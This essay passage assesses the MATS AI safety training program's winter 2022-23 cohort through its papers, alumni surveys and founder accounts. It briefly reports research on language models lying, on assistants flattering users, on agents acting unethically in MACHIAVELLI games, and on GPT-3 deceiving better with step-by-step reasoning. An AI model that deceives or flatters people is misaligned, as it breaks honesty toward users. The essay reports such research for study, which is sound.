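MATS lists three other papers. One describes a lie detector for language models. After a suspected lie, researchers ask the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and feed the answers to a simple classifier. They trained the detector on GPT-3.5 models prompted to lie, and it also worked on other models and other kinds of lies. In the second paper, researchers found that five AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, probably in part because people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. The third introduced MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games for measuring whether AI agents behave unethically to win points.

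MATS also names the scholars behind each paper and gives citation counts:

| Paper | Scholars credited | All authors | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in AI assistants | 1 | 19 | 757 |
| Steering Llama 2 | 4 | 6 | 671 |
| Activation engineering | 3 | 7 | 475 |
| Sparse probing | 1 | 6 | 331 |
| MACHIAVELLI | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| Lie detection | 3 | 8 | 87 |
| Maze-solving network | 2 | 6 | 22 |
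| Self-influencing forecasts | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The two most-cited papers account for over half of the 2,554 citations, and the cohort's contribution to them is the hardest to establish. Meg Tong was one of nineteen authors on the flattery paper, and the Llama 2 experiments must have come after the Berkeley phase.

Most of the other work also continued long after the Berkeley phase. Hänni's post, the clearest example of work that scholars completed during the program, was an interim report. Gurnee and colleagues published in May 2023, more than two months after that phase ended. They thanked SERI MATS for facilitating the collaborations that began the project, but the team also included researchers at Harvard and Northeastern and used computing power from MIT. The two papers from Evans's project followed in September. The program supported "The Reversal Curse" throughout, but Open Philanthropy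 paid for part of it, the Center for AI Safety provided hardware and OpenAI gave the team credits to use its models.

The forum post *ActAdd: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* describes the steering paper as a write-up of the earlier GPT-2 work with a few systematic tests added. Turner and the scholars did much of the early work, but Gavin Leech wrote the main text and designed new experiments, and Juan Vazquez ran the toxicity and sentiment tests. MATS does not credit either Leech or Vazquez as a scholar. The paper's LLaMA-3 results date from April 2024 at the earliest, because Meta released the model that month.

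The eight papers credit only 15 of the 58 scholars, about a quarter. Stickland, Hobbhahn, Hoogland and the four people on Hänni's team bring the total to 22. Some of the other 36 probably published too, since MATS's list is incomplete, but others may have abandoned their projects or decided that research was not for them, which a list of successful papers would not show.

It also does not show what would have happened without the program. Gurnee finished a PhD at MIT after MATS and might have written a similar paper there. In 2023, another group independently developed a steering method much like Turner's. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published the same finding as "The Reversal Curse" within days of it, using models they had trained from scratch.

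## What surveys and alumni accounts show

MATS does not seem to have published a review of the winter 2022–23 cohort. The December 2023 review by Drew and colleagues, first called a "postmortem" and now titled *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, covers the next cohort, which had 60 scholars. MATS also published a retrospective on the fifth cohort, which ran in winter 2023–24. The ratings in these two documents don't apply to the winter 2022–23 scholars, who had partly different mentors and a Scholar Support team in its first season.

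Drew and colleagues report that two mentors in summer 2023 dropped some trainees before the research phase, but had told them the odds before training began. The mentors may have added this warning after the winter in response to the April complaint that earlier trainees learned the odds too late, or they may always have given it.

### The 2024 alumni survey

The best evidence on careers is a survey of alumni from the first four cohorts, which MATS conducted in early to mid-2024 and published that September. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. By MATS's headline counts, the second, third and fourth cohorts had 31, 58 and 60 scholars, which would leave about eight for the first. The survey therefore probably left out people who stopped after the online training.

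Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Independent research can mean a well-funded project or a gap between jobs, so the 49% is a better measure of employment. Since MATS, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had not helped them progress.

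Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS also reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. If this means 78% of those who had published, it is about 38 people, or just over half of the 72 respondents. It can't mean 78% of all 72, because that would be 56 people and only about 49 had published. "Possibly" is also a weak claim, and MATS did not report the two answers separately. Some alumni reported a smaller effect, with 14% saying the program brought publication forward by one to six months and 10% saying by more than six.

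Among respondents, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Sixty-three percent met a research collaborator through the program, and 15% made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about.

The survey had no comparison group. Before the survey came out, Kidd argued that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. He also said that many rejected applicants were very proficient. Comparing scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place would therefore be a much better test of the program than asking scholars to imagine their lives without it. Kidd thought an independent analysis by a capable team was clearly better than an internal one.

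### How much the missing answers matter

About 85 alumni did not reply. If r is the share of them who were doing alignment work, the share for all alumni is

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × r

This gives 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing such work and 90% if all of them were. The same calculation works for the other main results:

| Measure | Respondents | If no non-respondent qualifies | If every non-respondent qualifies |
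|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment work | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Job or internship in alignment | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |

Neither extreme is plausible. People who had stayed in the field probably had more reason to reply, so the true share doing alignment work is likely below 78%. It would be 63% if half of the non-respondents were doing such work, and would fall below half only if fewer than about 26% of non-respondents were.

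Non-response may not have mattered much. In comments under the survey, MATS staff said they were separately finding out where each alumnus worked, since this was usually public. MATS later announced that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. If that figure came from tracking everyone, the bottom of the range is far too low. But the figure also covers later cohorts, and "safety or security" may be a broader category than alignment.

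MATS pooled the responses from all four cohorts, so it is harder to say anything about the winter cohort alone. If winter scholars replied at the average rate, about 27 of them responded. Anywhere from none to all of the 16 respondents who were not doing alignment work could have been winter scholars, so the share of winter respondents who were doing it could be anywhere from 41% to 100%, even before allowing for the people who did not reply. My best guess is that it was near the pooled figure, but I can't confirm that from the survey.

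*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, discusses a 2025 survey of alumni, but its results by cohort start with the fourth and so leave out MATS 3.0. It also warns that those who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful.

### Apollo Research and Timaeus

The strongest claims about what MATS changed come from founders. On May 30, about three months after the Berkeley phase ended, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, 2023) introduced a London organization that studies deception in AI systems by testing models' behavior and examining their internals. Hobbhahn later told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the program let people see each other's research progress without committing to anything.

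This mechanism is plausible and fits the launch announcement, in which Apollo Research said it could start with an unusually large team because many members had worked together before. A respondent to the alumni survey similarly wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS, but the response is anonymous and may also be Hobbhahn's, so it should not count as independent evidence.

Even if Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, someone else might have done similar work. ARC Evals, now called METR, was already testing models for dangerous capabilities. Apollo's founders thought their narrower and deeper approach would complement it, and that a second team would be worth having even without that difference. MATS therefore probably added an organization to a small existing field. Apollo Research has lasted, and is now leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation.

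Jesse Hoogland told the program that MATS was "the inflection point" in his becoming a technical safety researcher. He went on to lead Timaeus, an organization that says it began planning in June 2023 and lists Evan Hubinger, his MATS mentor, as an adviser.

The survey answer about Timaeus is more cautious than Hoogland's testimonial. The respondent, presumably one of the founders, wrote that the influence was "very hard to say". Something like the research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, the respondent thought, but "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". The respondent therefore credits the founders with the acceleration, and MATS only indirectly.

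In another answer, the respondent said that probably no version of the two conferences that led to the agenda would have happened without MATS. The respondent also said both that MATS sped them up by less than six months and that it sped them up by more than six months, perhaps because the answers differed between the two events. Self-reports like these are too rough to support a precise estimate of impact.

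According to Hoogland's LessWrong page, Timaeus's researchers are forming a new organization with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, and hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

### Other winter scholars

Most of the named accounts are favorable. Lisa Thiergart, who was in Alex Turner's stream, said working with the team made "a life-changing difference". She was later a research lead at MIRI, and Turner and Cloud now list her as a senior director at the SL5 task force. Kay Kozaronek told MATS that the program taught him research engineering, science communication and fundraising. He now works on AI Safety Connect, which brings together diplomats and people in AI safety.

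Thomas Larsen said he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone, according to MATS's 2026 homepage. His estimate covers two cohorts, since he was also a scholar in summer 2022. He continued his MATS work at MIRI and then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

These testimonials come from pages that recruit new applicants, so they are unlikely to include bad experiences. For example, in MATS's *Jay Bailey*, Bailey calls the program "an excellent environment to get productive work done", but in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he writes that he didn't get a great deal done.

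Bailey was a software engineer who had already received a grant to study alignment for five months, as he explains in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. He applied to many mentors because he just wanted to get into MATS. Both Owain Evans and Beth Barnes accepted him, which confirms that Barnes was selecting scholars that winter. He chose Evans because he doubted that governments or companies would pay attention to the tests of dangerous capabilities that Barnes worked on, and he did not know that her group was already testing GPT-4.

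Evans supervised closely, but his projects weren't ready when the scholars arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another scholar found within a day or two that GPT-3 became better at deception when they prompted it to reason step by step. Evans asked them not to publish because he feared the result would help people build more capable systems. Bailey disagreed but accepted the decision, and became less inclined to start things on his own. He also spent time on mathematics, although his strength was engineering, partly because people around him wanted to solve the whole alignment problem.

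Bailey did find the events useful, and he met his next collaborator at an office that MATS encouraged scholars to visit. After the winter program he tried mechanistic interpretability, applied to MATS again under Neel Nanda, and gave up during the research sprint. So his remarks about Nanda's training, which Drew and colleagues attribute to a winter 2022–23 trainee, concern a later round and are not evidence that Nanda dropped anyone that winter. By the end of 2023, Bailey had returned to testing models, and the British government's AI task force had hired him.

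MATS's pages are also unreliable about who was in which cohort. Bailey's profile has the description of the summer 2022 cohort, though he finished shortly before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The homepage places Johannes Treutlein in summer 2022 and Nina Panickssery, who led the Llama 2 steering paper under the name Rimsky, in summer 2023. MATS credits papers by both of them to the winter cohort, so some of the eight papers on its list probably came as much from other cohorts as from this one.

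The anonymous survey answers include more criticism. One person said that without MATS they would probably have spent more time learning to code, and another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job. Someone else complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. The most negative respondent called the experience slightly negative overall. They said it had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they did not blame MATS alone.

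Any of these people could have been in another cohort. MATS also asked only whether the program had harmed outcomes that respondents had already reported, such as jobs and publications, so people with nothing to report had less opportunity to complain. The wording of one neutral answer does show that it came from an extension scholar from early 2023, who had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS 3.1 into a thesis project.

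### Did the program draw in too many people?

By spring 2023, critics were arguing that programs like MATS were growing the field too fast. They worried that there would be more aspiring researchers than jobs, that some trainees would make AI more capable instead of safer, and that newcomers who deferred to their mentors would weaken the field's thinking. Kidd replied in May with *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, agreeing that the concerns were real and important.

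Kidd pointed out that alumni were creating jobs. Apollo, Leap Labs (a start-up) and a team at MIRI had all come from the program. He expected more employers and funders to follow, and said that scholars who returned to academia or industry still counted as successes if they did more alignment work or gained skills for later.

The survey partly supports him. About half of the respondents had alignment jobs or internships, but 39% said job recommendations would help them. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. The shortage of openings for juniors persists. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organizations had too few senior people to supervise beginners and therefore hired very selectively, so promising candidates could not get in.

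Kidd's main argument on capabilities was about whom MATS selected. Mentors chose technically strong people, most of whom would have gone into AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly to people already worried about AI risk, asked difficult questions about safety, and paid much less than an industry internship. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of doing harm, but it also means that the more committed applicants were before they arrived, the less credit MATS can take for their later safety work.

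In the survey, one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities. Two more alumni who replied later said they were too, which would make it three of 74, or about 4%. People who had left safety work may have been less likely to reply, so the real share could be higher. Kidd's argument allowed for some alumni working on capabilities, because he thought one more typical MATS scholar in safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, many of whom did "pointless stuff like image generation".

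I don't think the ratio is strong enough evidence for that. Kidd gave no data for it, and two of the three alumni worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability. That work matters, although one of the two described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The organizers also became less satisfied with their selection. After summer 2023, Drew and colleagues concluded that some scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that better screening could have identified them when they applied.

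The worry about deference is the hardest to test because the survey measured careers and publications, not independent thinking. Kidd said that MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views. It also mixed streams in housing and discussion groups, and required each scholar to write a research plan. Respondents valued their peers highly, which fits his claim that scholars learned from many people besides their mentors. But one respondent said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which Kidd would call downloading but a critic could call deference.
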